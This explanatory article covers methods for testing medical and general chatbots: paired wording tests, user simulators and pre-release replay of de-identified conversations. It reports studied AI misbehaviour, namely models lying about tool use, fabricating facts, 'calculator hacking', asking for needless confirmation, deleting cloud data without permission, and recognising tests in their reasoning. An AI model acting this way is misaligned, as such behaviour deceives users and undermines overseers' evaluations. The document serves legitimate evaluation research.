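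A developer can look for rare errors more directly by building a test around them. To test de-identifiers, the researchers in the 2020 Swedish experiment collected 100 sentences for each of the 12 most common diseases named after doctors. A hospital could give similar raw sentences to two clinical models, one trained on raw notes and one on sanitized notes, and have a clinician read every case where the answers differ. It could do the same for drugs that the de-identifier often flags. Even if a model made no errors on 100 independent sentences about one disease, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

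## Testing advice on real patients' wording and with real users

A model that does well on clinical notes may still give poor advice when a patient writes to it directly. Developers often test medical advice on case descriptions in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts and stated them clearly. Abinitha Gourabathina, lead author on three studies of this problem, told MIT News that models are often trained and tested on exam questions "but then used in tasks that are pretty far from that".

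Tidy test cases leave out the hesitation, strong feelings and typing errors that appear in patients' writing and should not change the advice. They also leave out the patient's decisions about what to mention, which questions to answer and when to stop.

### Counting changed answers in pairs

Suppose Mrs Parkinson asks a chatbot about her wrist before she goes to the clinic. She might write "I slipped on ice and my wrist really hurts" or "I think I slipped on ice and my wrist maybe hurts". A paired test checks whether such differences change the advice:

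1. Take a real or invented case and change one detail that should not matter.
2. Have clinicians confirm that the right advice is the same for both versions.
3. Give the model each version in a separate conversation, with the same settings.
4. Give it the original again, to find out how often the advice changes when the text does not.
5. Count the pairs in which the advice changed, separately for each direction.

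The table shows an invented result for 1,000 pairs.

| | Changed version: see a doctor | Changed version: stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Original: see a doctor | 640 | 60 |
| Original: stay at home | 30 | 270 |

The advice changed in 90 pairs (9%). Sixty of those changes were towards less care and 30 towards more, so the share of patients sent to a doctor fell from 70% to 67%. Someone who compared only those two percentages would see the 3-point fall but miss the other 60 changes, which cancel out because 30 went in each direction.

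McNemar's test checks whether the changes lean in one direction by more than chance would explain. It uses only the pairs that changed:

McNemar statistic = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

If the wording had no directional effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 10 or more about 0.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the net shift is about 1.1 to 4.9 points.

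The test can't detect changes that cancel out. With 45 changes in each direction, the statistic would be zero, although 9% of patients would get different advice. If 5% of answers also change when the model gets the original text twice, the new wording accounts for only about 4 of the 9 points.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. Rewrites of the same patient's message aren't independent, so the researcher should group all versions of a case when computing a confidence interval. A changed answer isn't necessarily worse, because the original advice may have been wrong. To count errors, the researcher needs to know the right advice for each case.

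### Tone, gender and typing errors

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, made nine kinds of change to 61 cancer cases generated by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions specific to one sex. They used simple rules to change punctuation, spacing and capital letters and to add typing errors, and a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to rewrite the gender and tone.

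GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, then answered each message in the role of a physician. Llama-3-8B also labeled whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, recommended a visit, or recommended a test, referral or other medical resource.

The models' answers varied even when the message stayed the same, so the researchers measured that variation and subtracted it. The table shows the remainder, in percentage points, for the advice on managing at home.

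| Change to the message | Extra changes in advice | Extra cases wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Colourful language, such as "Oh god" at the start of a message, had the largest effect. But even putting the whole message in lower case, as many people do on a phone, made the models wrongly tell more patients to manage at home. The models' overall accuracy did not change, presumably because other errors became rarer, so an accuracy score alone would not have shown the extra undertreatment.

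After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Differences also appeared when the researchers removed all gender markers and grouped patients by the gender that each model guessed. Removing "Mrs" and "her" from a message may therefore not be enough to make the advice equal.

The typing errors were a crude imitation of real ones. A program inserted or replaced letters at a random 3% of positions, or about 15 errors in a 500-character message, producing text such as "feWw days". Real typists make different mistakes, such as hitting a neighbouring key or spelling a drug's name by ear, and those might affect a model more or less than random ones.

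In a second experiment, the models diagnosed patients in 1,333 exam-style cases. Seven of the changes lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 9.1 points, depending on the change and the format. The average loss was nearly the same when the models read a written case (7.5 points) as when they read a conversation with several questions (7.6 points), although the researchers describe the problem as worse in conversation.

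### Comparing models with clinicians

A model that changes its advice when the tone changes may be responding sensibly if clinicians do the same. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) therefore collected answers from 36 American medical students as well as from GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a larger version of Palmyra-Med. They made 800 texts from 200 cases. For half the cases, the versions differed in gender or tone. For the other half, GPT-4 turned the written case into a conversation between a doctor and a patient, then into a summary of the patient's answers. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

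The researchers concluded that gender and tone affected the models more than the students. They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other. This is a poor measure of stability when one answer is very common. If a model recommends managing at home in 5% of cases, its mutual information can't exceed 0.29 bits, even if its answers never change. For someone who recommends it in 40% of cases, the limit is 0.97 bits.

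The models in this study hardly ever recommended managing at home, while the students did so about 37 percentage points more often. The models' low scores may therefore partly reflect their uniform caution. The results would have been easier to interpret if the study had reported how often the advice changed from the original, compared with how often it changed when the original was simply repeated.

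The researchers did calculate change rates for the conversations and summaries, and here the pattern was reversed, with the students' advice changing about 20% more than the models'. Students recommended managing at home over 30% more often for the summaries than for the original cases, and medical resources 20% less often. The models' advice was similar on average across formats. Different students read each version and they often disagreed, so some of the changes would have happened regardless of format, but that would not explain a consistent move towards less care.

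One possible explanation is that GPT-4's versions left out or played down important symptoms. Another is that models interpret text written by a model better than people do. In either case, clinicians who label AI-written summaries for a developer could give different "right answers" than they would for the original cases.

### Ten physicians and five models

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, ran a larger test with ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. Five models answered the same three questions about 6,232 scenarios made from 1,954 cases, and the physicians read 2,454 of them. The majority vote of three physicians who had read the original version counted as the right answer. The tone changes were milder than in the earlier work. GPT-4o added at most one or two words to a sentence, such as "really" for a colourful tone or "maybe" for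 an uncertain one.

On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. These figures aren't a fair baseline for the tone results because they include exam-style cases, while the researchers changed the tone only in Reddit posts and cancer patients' messages. To avoid this mismatch, the next table covers only the Reddit posts, showing average accuracy on the three questions, in percent.

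| | Original | Colourful tone | Uncertain tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5 | 64.2 | 67.9 |

A colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points and the physicians' by 5. The physicians' loss is probably overstated, because the physicians who read the original posts had helped decide the right answers by voting, which raised their scores. Different physicians read the rewritten posts, and their votes didn't affect the right answers.

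The rewriting might also have changed which advice was right. To check this, the researchers kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. GPT-4o still lost an average of 3.6 points across all the changes in gender and tone, while Llama lost 3.5, Qwen 13.0 and DeepSeek 14.2. The last figure is doubtful because DeepSeek's reported losses on the three separate questions average only 10.9.

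The physicians gained 0.8 points on these cases, but this is little evidence of how stable they are, because the researchers had selected the cases for physicians' agreement between versions.

MedGemma lost only 1.3 points, but its stability is of little value because it was right on just 74.2% of the original cases, and always giving the most common answer would have scored about 84% to 85%. A model that ignores much of what the patient writes can be very stable, so change rates should be reported with accuracy.

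### Why one tone can push advice both ways

In one Reddit post, someone described stomach pain after a spicy lunch. Neither the physicians nor any of the five models recommended tests. When GPT-4o rewrote the post to sound less certain, all five models recommended tests or another medical resource, while the physicians' answer stayed the same.

In another case, a cancer patient reported a week of pain and difficulty when swallowing. GPT-4o rewrote the message to say "some difficulty swallowing" and to ask whether it was "likely" a side effect. The physicians recommended a visit and tests for both versions, but four of the five models stopped recommending either a visit or tests after the rewrite.

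The same kind of rewriting led to unnecessary tests for one patient and less care for another who had a worrying symptom. These two errors would cancel out in a net shift.

The studies also disagree about whether altered wording leads models to recommend more care or less. In *The Medium is the Message*, it led to less. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and altered wording often increased this tendency. The first study's data came from written replies to patients, and the second's came from answers to yes-or-no questions. The models and rewriting instructions also differed, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. A developer can't assume that a model will err on the side of caution when the wording is unusual, and needs to test the exact model, instructions and kind of reply that will be used with patients.

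### When a detail is not irrelevant

The strongest objection to these tests is that the altered details may matter. "Some difficulty swallowing" can mean a milder problem than "difficulty swallowing". Gender can affect the likelihood of a disease even when both sexes get it, so removing sex-specific conditions such as ovarian cancer does not solve the problem. Someone who writes "Oh god" may be in more pain than someone who doesn't.

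Physicians' agreement is useful evidence against this objection but doesn't disprove it. *Sense and Sensitivity* acknowledges that a yes-or-no answer can stay the same while the case becomes more or less urgent. In a stricter test, physicians would also say how soon the patient needs care, and some would see both versions side by side after giving their separate answers.

Extra spaces and lower-case letters carry almost no medical meaning, so their effects in the 2025 study are some of the clearest evidence that models responded to details they should have ignored. However, that study used models from GPT-4's generation, and even the 2026 study used none of the leading models of late 2026. The results are a good reason to test a current model, though they can't reliably predict how often its advice would change.

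None of these studies compared de-identified records with raw ones, so they measure sensitivity to wording rather than the gap between the two kinds of record. The Reddit posts were already de-identified, GPT-4 had invented the cancer cases, and language models had written most of the changes in tone and gender.

Removing gender comes closest to what a de-identifier does. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, this change lowered average accuracy by about 4 points for GPT-4o and 11 for Qwen, compared with about 2 for the physicians. But a de-identifier would usually make different changes. For example, the placeholder version of Mrs Parkinson's note hides her name but keeps "Mrs" and "her".

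A hospital could measure how much results differ between raw messages and their sanitized copies by running the same paired test on them. It would need to share only the four counts in the table.

### When a language model plays the user

A paired test uses a fixed patient message, but in a real conversation the patient's next message depends on the model's last answer. Developers often automate the user's side with a simulator, a language model that is given a written goal and plays someone pursuing it.

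Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent helps customers change flights, return goods and so on. A program then checks whether the airline's or shop's database is in the expected state. The people and simulators received the same 165 tasks and dealt with the same agent, built on GPT-5.2.

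The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

Differences in the conversations may explain why the agent had an easier time with most simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and other details at the start, while people often waited for the agent to ask. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators were more likely to politely try another approach.

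A medical chatbot tested with such a simulator might never receive a message that says only "wrist hurts". The first message would already include the fall, the date and the pain score, so the test would not show whether the chatbot asks about them. Regular patterns in the simulator's behavior might also help a model recognize that it is being tested.

Simulators' ratings of the conversation were also unreliable. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and as more pleasant to deal with again, but was slightly less likely to consider the task complete. The benchmark's automatic check also matched people's views poorly. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations the check failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed.

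The 451 participants were paid to play assigned roles. Someone with a real flight to change might read more carefully and persist for longer, so some of the gap in success could come from the study's design. The study still compares people with simulators given the same instructions, which most benchmarks don't do.

### Whom the simulator represents

The choice of user simulator can change the result as much as a new version of the agent might. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulator. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed the simulator between two tests might mistake a difference of up to nine points for an improvement in the agent.

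The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent had failed in all five attempts with a simulator to tasks it had completed in all five, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design. The table shows the results for American participants and for people aged 18 to 34 in the other countries.

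| Participants | Calibration error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 11.7 | 50.6% |
| African American Vernacular English | 20.3 | 39.4% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |

The calibration error is the average distance, in percentage points, between the simulated and human success rates at each difficulty level. For speakers of Standard American English, the simulator's overall average was almost exactly right because overestimates at some levels cancelled underestimates at others, but its calibration error was still 11.7 points.

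Some of this error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five attempts in a row, so some tasks in the "0%" group were probably not that hard. People would then appear to do better than the simulator on the hardest tasks even if the simulator were perfect. Running the simulator again on the chosen tasks would have removed this bias.

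That problem can't explain the difference between dialects, because every group had the same pool of tasks and the same simulated scores. The 11-point gap in success between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was largest, at about 19 points, among people aged 55 and over, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not significant.

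The failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. They attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated users to the agent alone and 40.0% to the user. With real people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated conversations would probably work on the agent's mistakes and overlook the misunderstandings that caused most of the failures with real people. In medicine, helping patients avoid such misunderstandings is part of giving good advice.

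### Members of the public with medical questions

Retail tasks provide only indirect evidence about medical advice. Zhou's and Seshadri's teams both caution that their results may not carry over to health care, where conversations can be longer and the user may not know which facts matter.

Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford ran a more direct test, a randomized, preregistered study of language models as medical assistants for the general public. They titled the 2025 version *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026. The title's finding is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a model's exam score, because patients benefit from the model's knowledge only if the conversation conveys it to them.

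Several things can go wrong along the way. A patient may leave out the symptom that matters, the model may fail to ask about it, or the patient may misunderstand a correct answer or decide not to follow it. Separating these causes takes at least four conditions, all with the same medical cases:

- the model alone, with the full written case
- people with the model
- people without it, using whatever they would normally use
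- a simulator with the model

The difference between the first two conditions shows how much performance is lost in the interaction. Comparing people with and without the model shows whether it helps them, which a high score for the model alone cannot establish. The simulator is a useful substitute for real users only if its results resemble those of people using the model. If they resemble the model's score with the full case, the simulator is probably presenting the facts too neatly.

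### What simulators are good for

Simulators can run thousands of conversations overnight at little cost, and a developer can repeat the same test after every change to the model. They also allow tests that would be unsafe or unethical with patients, such as one in which someone describes a heart attack and the model might tell them to wait. Because the simulated patients are invented, these tests don't put a real patient's privacy at risk.

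For these reasons, Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping simulators for broad comparisons and checking the main conclusions with people on a smaller set of tasks. That set should cover every subject area and include both easy and hard tasks. If two agents swap ranks when people replace the simulator, the simulated ranking is not a safe basis for choosing between them.

Rewriting a simulator's instructions doesn't always make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to correct the faults they had found, then tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with instructions to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the worst-represented groups.

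Using a stronger model to simulate users may not make them more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) studied coding and writing conversations and found that larger models were better simulators in only some model families. The researchers had a language model describe how each user made requests, gave background information and responded to answers. They then grouped similar descriptions and used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how differently real and simulated users were distributed across the groups.

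Real users also differ from one another, so the researchers measured the divergence between two sets of real conversations with similar goals. It was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best of 24 simulators diverged from real users by 0.246 for coding, about nine times the human figure, and by 0.411 for writing. A combination of two simulators with different habits was closer to real users than either was alone.

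When the researchers compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions of behaviour, every simulator looked close to real users. The simulated conversations had the same goals as the real ones, so they used many of the same words. Simulated users can therefore behave very differently from real users even when the text of their conversations is similar.

A simulator that works well for one purpose may work poorly for another, so a good published score doesn't replace checking it on the intended task. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, nearly matched the best simulator in the coding comparison. On Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, it scored 46.9 out of 100 for similarity to people, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

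### Calibrating a simulator with 100 people

A small human sample can also correct a simulated success rate. Suppose a chatbot gives a simulated patient the right advice in 76% of 1,000 cases. The developer picks 100 of those cases at random and has a different person play the patient in each one, with these results:

| | Right advice with a person | Wrong advice with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice with the simulator | 55 | 20 |
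| Wrong advice with the simulator | 7 | 18 |

The chatbot was right in 75 of these cases with the simulator and 62 with people, so the simulator overestimated its accuracy by 13 points. Subtracting 13 from 76 gives a corrected estimate of 63%. McNemar's test applies here too, because each case has two results. The statistic is (20 − 7)² / 27 = 6.3, which is strong enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that the simulator is unbiased.

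However, the corrected success rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 53% to 73%. The 100 human conversations alone would have given 62%, with an interval of almost the same width. The 1,000 simulated conversations added little or no precision because the simulated and human results differed in 27 of the 100 cases.

With only 17 disagreements, 15 in one direction and 2 in the other, the correction would still be 13 points, but the interval would shrink to about 8 points either side. A simulator with a consistent bias can therefore be more useful than one that is right on average but wrong about individual cases.

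A correction also applies only to people like those in the sample. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the simulator overestimated success by about 11 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and hardly at all for speakers of Standard American English. A correction based mostly on the second group would leave almost all of the error for the first. The developer needs enough people from each important group to estimate that group's correction separately. The developer should also repeat the check after any major change to the chatbot, since a new version may ask different questions and expose different weaknesses in the simulator.

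A developer who uses the human conversations to improve the simulator should test the new version with different people and cases, because it may only have learned to reproduce the first 100 conversations. Real conversations from earlier users can help show how people write when they have a problem of their own, which paid volunteers with an assigned illness can only imitate.

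## Replaying de-identified conversations before a release

A company that already runs a chatbot can test a new model before release by giving it real conversations from earlier users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call deployment simulation, at OpenAI on its GPT-5 series. The method avoids the faults of simulated users because real people wrote the messages. However, the new model answers de-identified text before release and raw input afterwards.

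### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has six steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Run a program that removes account details and other identifying information.
3. Cut each conversation off after the chosen message and keep everything before it.
4. Have the new model write the next answer.
5. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, then count how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
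6. After the release, grade live answers in the same way and compare the rates.

Suppose Mrs Parkinson asked GPT-5.2 three questions about her wrist. A replay might keep the conversation through her third question and have GPT-5.4 answer that question. GPT-5.4 would be continuing from GPT-5.2's earlier answers, and the replay would not show how Mrs Parkinson would have reacted to the new answer. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments.

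The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and requests from other companies' software, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

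The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search. GPT-5 graded only the last answer in each conversation. If it made the same mistakes on replayed and live answers, the two rates could match and both be wrong.

### Predicting which behaviours would increase

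OpenAI already tested new models on difficult prompts, real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether each method correctly predicted a rise or fall in nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, which gave 27 comparisons. They counted a change as large if the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Change in the live rate | Comparisons | Replay correct | Difficult prompts correct |
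|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Replay did better than the difficult prompts only on large changes. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors on large changes concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, replay scored 9 out of 10 on large changes and the difficult prompts scored 7. Much of replay's lead therefore comes from this one category, although the errors do show a real weakness of fixed tests, which can't reveal a change when every model passes.

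### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measured the error in a forecast by dividing the larger of the forecast and live rates by the smaller. For example, a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 answers and a live rate of 15 give an error of 1.5. The median error was also 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

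| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast would have been a valuable warning, because lies about tools more than tripled. The last forecast was about calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast suggested that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

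Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes and in only 3 of the other 9. Grouping the categories this way favours replay, because the assumption of no change is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. A developer can't tell before the release which group a category will belong to.

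Across 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the live rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release, then replaced them six weeks later after improving their software. The replacement came after the release, but the researchers had not yet looked at the live results. The original forecasts did not significantly outperform either the difficult prompts or GPT-5.2's rates. The final forecasts were closer to the live results than the difficult prompts were in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count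 this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results.

OpenAI also replayed conversations before releasing GPT-5.5, according to that model's system card, a safety report published with a release. OpenAI later changed its software so much that it could not fairly check the forecasts from that replay, according to the GPT-5.6 system card.

### Old conversations and an artificial environment

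A forecast can be wrong because people start using the new model differently, or because the test environment differs from the live service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The ratio of the live rate to the forecast is then the product of two ratios:

live rate / forecast = (live rate / same-model replay) × (same-model replay / forecast)

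The first ratio measures the effect of the environment, and the second measures the effect of using old conversations. Suppose the live rate is 30, the same-model replay gives 20 and the forecast is 40. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so the errors partly cancel and the forecast is too high by a factor of only 1.33.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that produced the replayed answers and the software behind the live service. They have since fixed it.

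Using more recent conversations might reduce the other error. For the median category, the live rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. But OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during that time, which could explain some of the variation.

By July 2026 the environment error was smaller. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations using the same model, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Chance could explain most of the disallowed-content errors, but several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained that way.

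### An effect of de-identification would count as environment error

Williams and colleagues did not measure the effect of de-identification. They state that a program removed account-linked identifiers and identifiable information before they used the conversations in their evaluations, but they do not say what the program put in their place or how many identifiers it missed.

The study's procedure implies that GPT-5.4 wrote its live answers from the original text and its replayed answers from de-identified text. If so, the environment error combines any effect of de-identification with the effects of differences in software and tools. This is an inference from the method, not a finding of the study.

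De-identification could plausibly affect some of the behaviours counted in the replays. Suppose Mrs Parkinson asks for the opening hours of Millbrook Clinic. In the live conversation, the model searches for the clinic and finds its hours. In a replay with placeholders, it has to find the opening hours of "[PLACE]". It might ask which clinic she means, or it might invent an answer and claim to have looked it up. Such invented answers would make the replays overstate how often the model lies about using tools.

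De-identification could also make a model look safer than it is, because a model might write crueller harassment about a named person than about "[NAME]". The harassment forecasts were too low for all three models, at 38.6 against a live rate of 70.4 for GPT-5.1, 29.2 against 56.0 for GPT-5.2, and 36.5 against 63.4 for GPT-5.4. Missing names are one possible reason, but other differences between the replay and the live service could have the same effect.

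A small environment error is only limited reassurance. If one conversation in 20 contains an identifier, and removing it doubles the rate of some misbehaviour in those conversations, the overall rate rises by only 5%. An error of 1.05 would be hard to distinguish from the other errors. The effects of de-identification and of different software could also cancel each other out.

### The missing experiment

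OpenAI could measure the effect directly by replaying the same conversations in raw and de-identified form inside its secure system.

| Answer | Text the model receives | Software and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Raw | Live service |
| Raw replay | Raw | Test environment |
| De-identified replay | De-identified | Test environment |

Comparing the live answers with the raw replay would show the effect of the environment, and comparing the two replays would show the effect of de-identification. The published study includes only the first and third rows.

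Both replays should use the same model, settings and cut-off point. A second raw replay would show how much the answers vary by chance, and a replay with surrogates would show whether surrogates do less harm than placeholders. Placeholders could also cause grading errors, so people with permission to read the conversations should check a sample of the pairs with different grades.

The experiment would need many conversations because most of these behaviours are rare. Suppose the rate is 50 per 100,000 in one version and 75 per 100,000 in the other. Assuming independent answers, a test at the 5% level would need about 157,000 conversations in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 5 and 7.5 per 100,000, it would need about 1.6 million in each. Limiting the sample to conversations from which the de-identifier removed something would exclude identical pairs,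 which would otherwise make up most of the sample.

The raw replay would use personal data that OpenAI now removes before its evaluations, so it would need a clear legal basis and perhaps specific consent. It could be run on a model already in use. The tools should be simulated or read-only, so that a replayed request to email Mrs Parkinson's daughter does not send a real email. Only the counts would have to leave the secure system.

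### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

Williams and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in live conversations, replays of its own conversations, and conventional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as real use or a test. Other monitors searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was being tested. They also searched for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor its work.

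| Source | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

Replayed conversations looked far more like real use than any conventional test did. The judge's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the live conversations that it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

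We can learn little about de-identification from the first column, because the judge may have read de-identified text in both cases. The researchers say they removed identifiers before any use in their evaluations, which would include the live conversations. If so, any placeholders appeared in both sets of conversations and could not have helped the judge tell them apart. The result does suggest that de-identified text rarely looks like a test, since the judge classified only about 5% of it as one.

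Similar percentages also don't prove that a model can't tell a replay from a live conversation, because the judge only had to separate real use from tests. A classifier trained to separate live answers from replayed ones, like those used to compare raw and sanitized notes, might find differences that the judge had no reason to look for.

The chain-of-thought results are more relevant, because GPT-5.2 would have reasoned about raw text in the live conversations and de-identified text in the replays. If placeholders had made it suspicious, it should have mentioned tests more often in the replays. It mentioned them less often, in about 21 of 300,000 replays compared with 54 of 299,000 live conversations. But the difference in tools may have hidden a small effect of de-identification. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributed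 the higher rate in live conversations to tool errors and other surprises, which can lead a model to suspect a test. A model may also notice something odd without writing it down.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replay is harder when the model acts as an agent, because its next step depends on files, websites and other software that may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

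They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 repeated the last turn, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had four aids:

- the original conversation, including the tools' real responses
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool requests and responses
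- read-only access to some online services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated versions of each turn and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. The researchers had alternately improved the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the judge was not deliberately weak, but a stronger model might still find differences.

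With these simulated tools, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in replays of its own tasks as it had in the original work. This is encouraging evidence about the tools, but we can learn little from it about de-identification. Williams and colleagues describe the ChatGPT conversations as de-identified but make an exception for the coding experiment, so the coding agent may have received raw text in both the original work and the replays.

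In July 2026, OpenAI used the method to forecast that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI then monitored its employees' use of the new model and found increases of similar size. The judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated version for the real one 42% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a less reassuring result from replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions in 73 of Sol's replays and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The last figure is not directly comparable because several models produced the original work.

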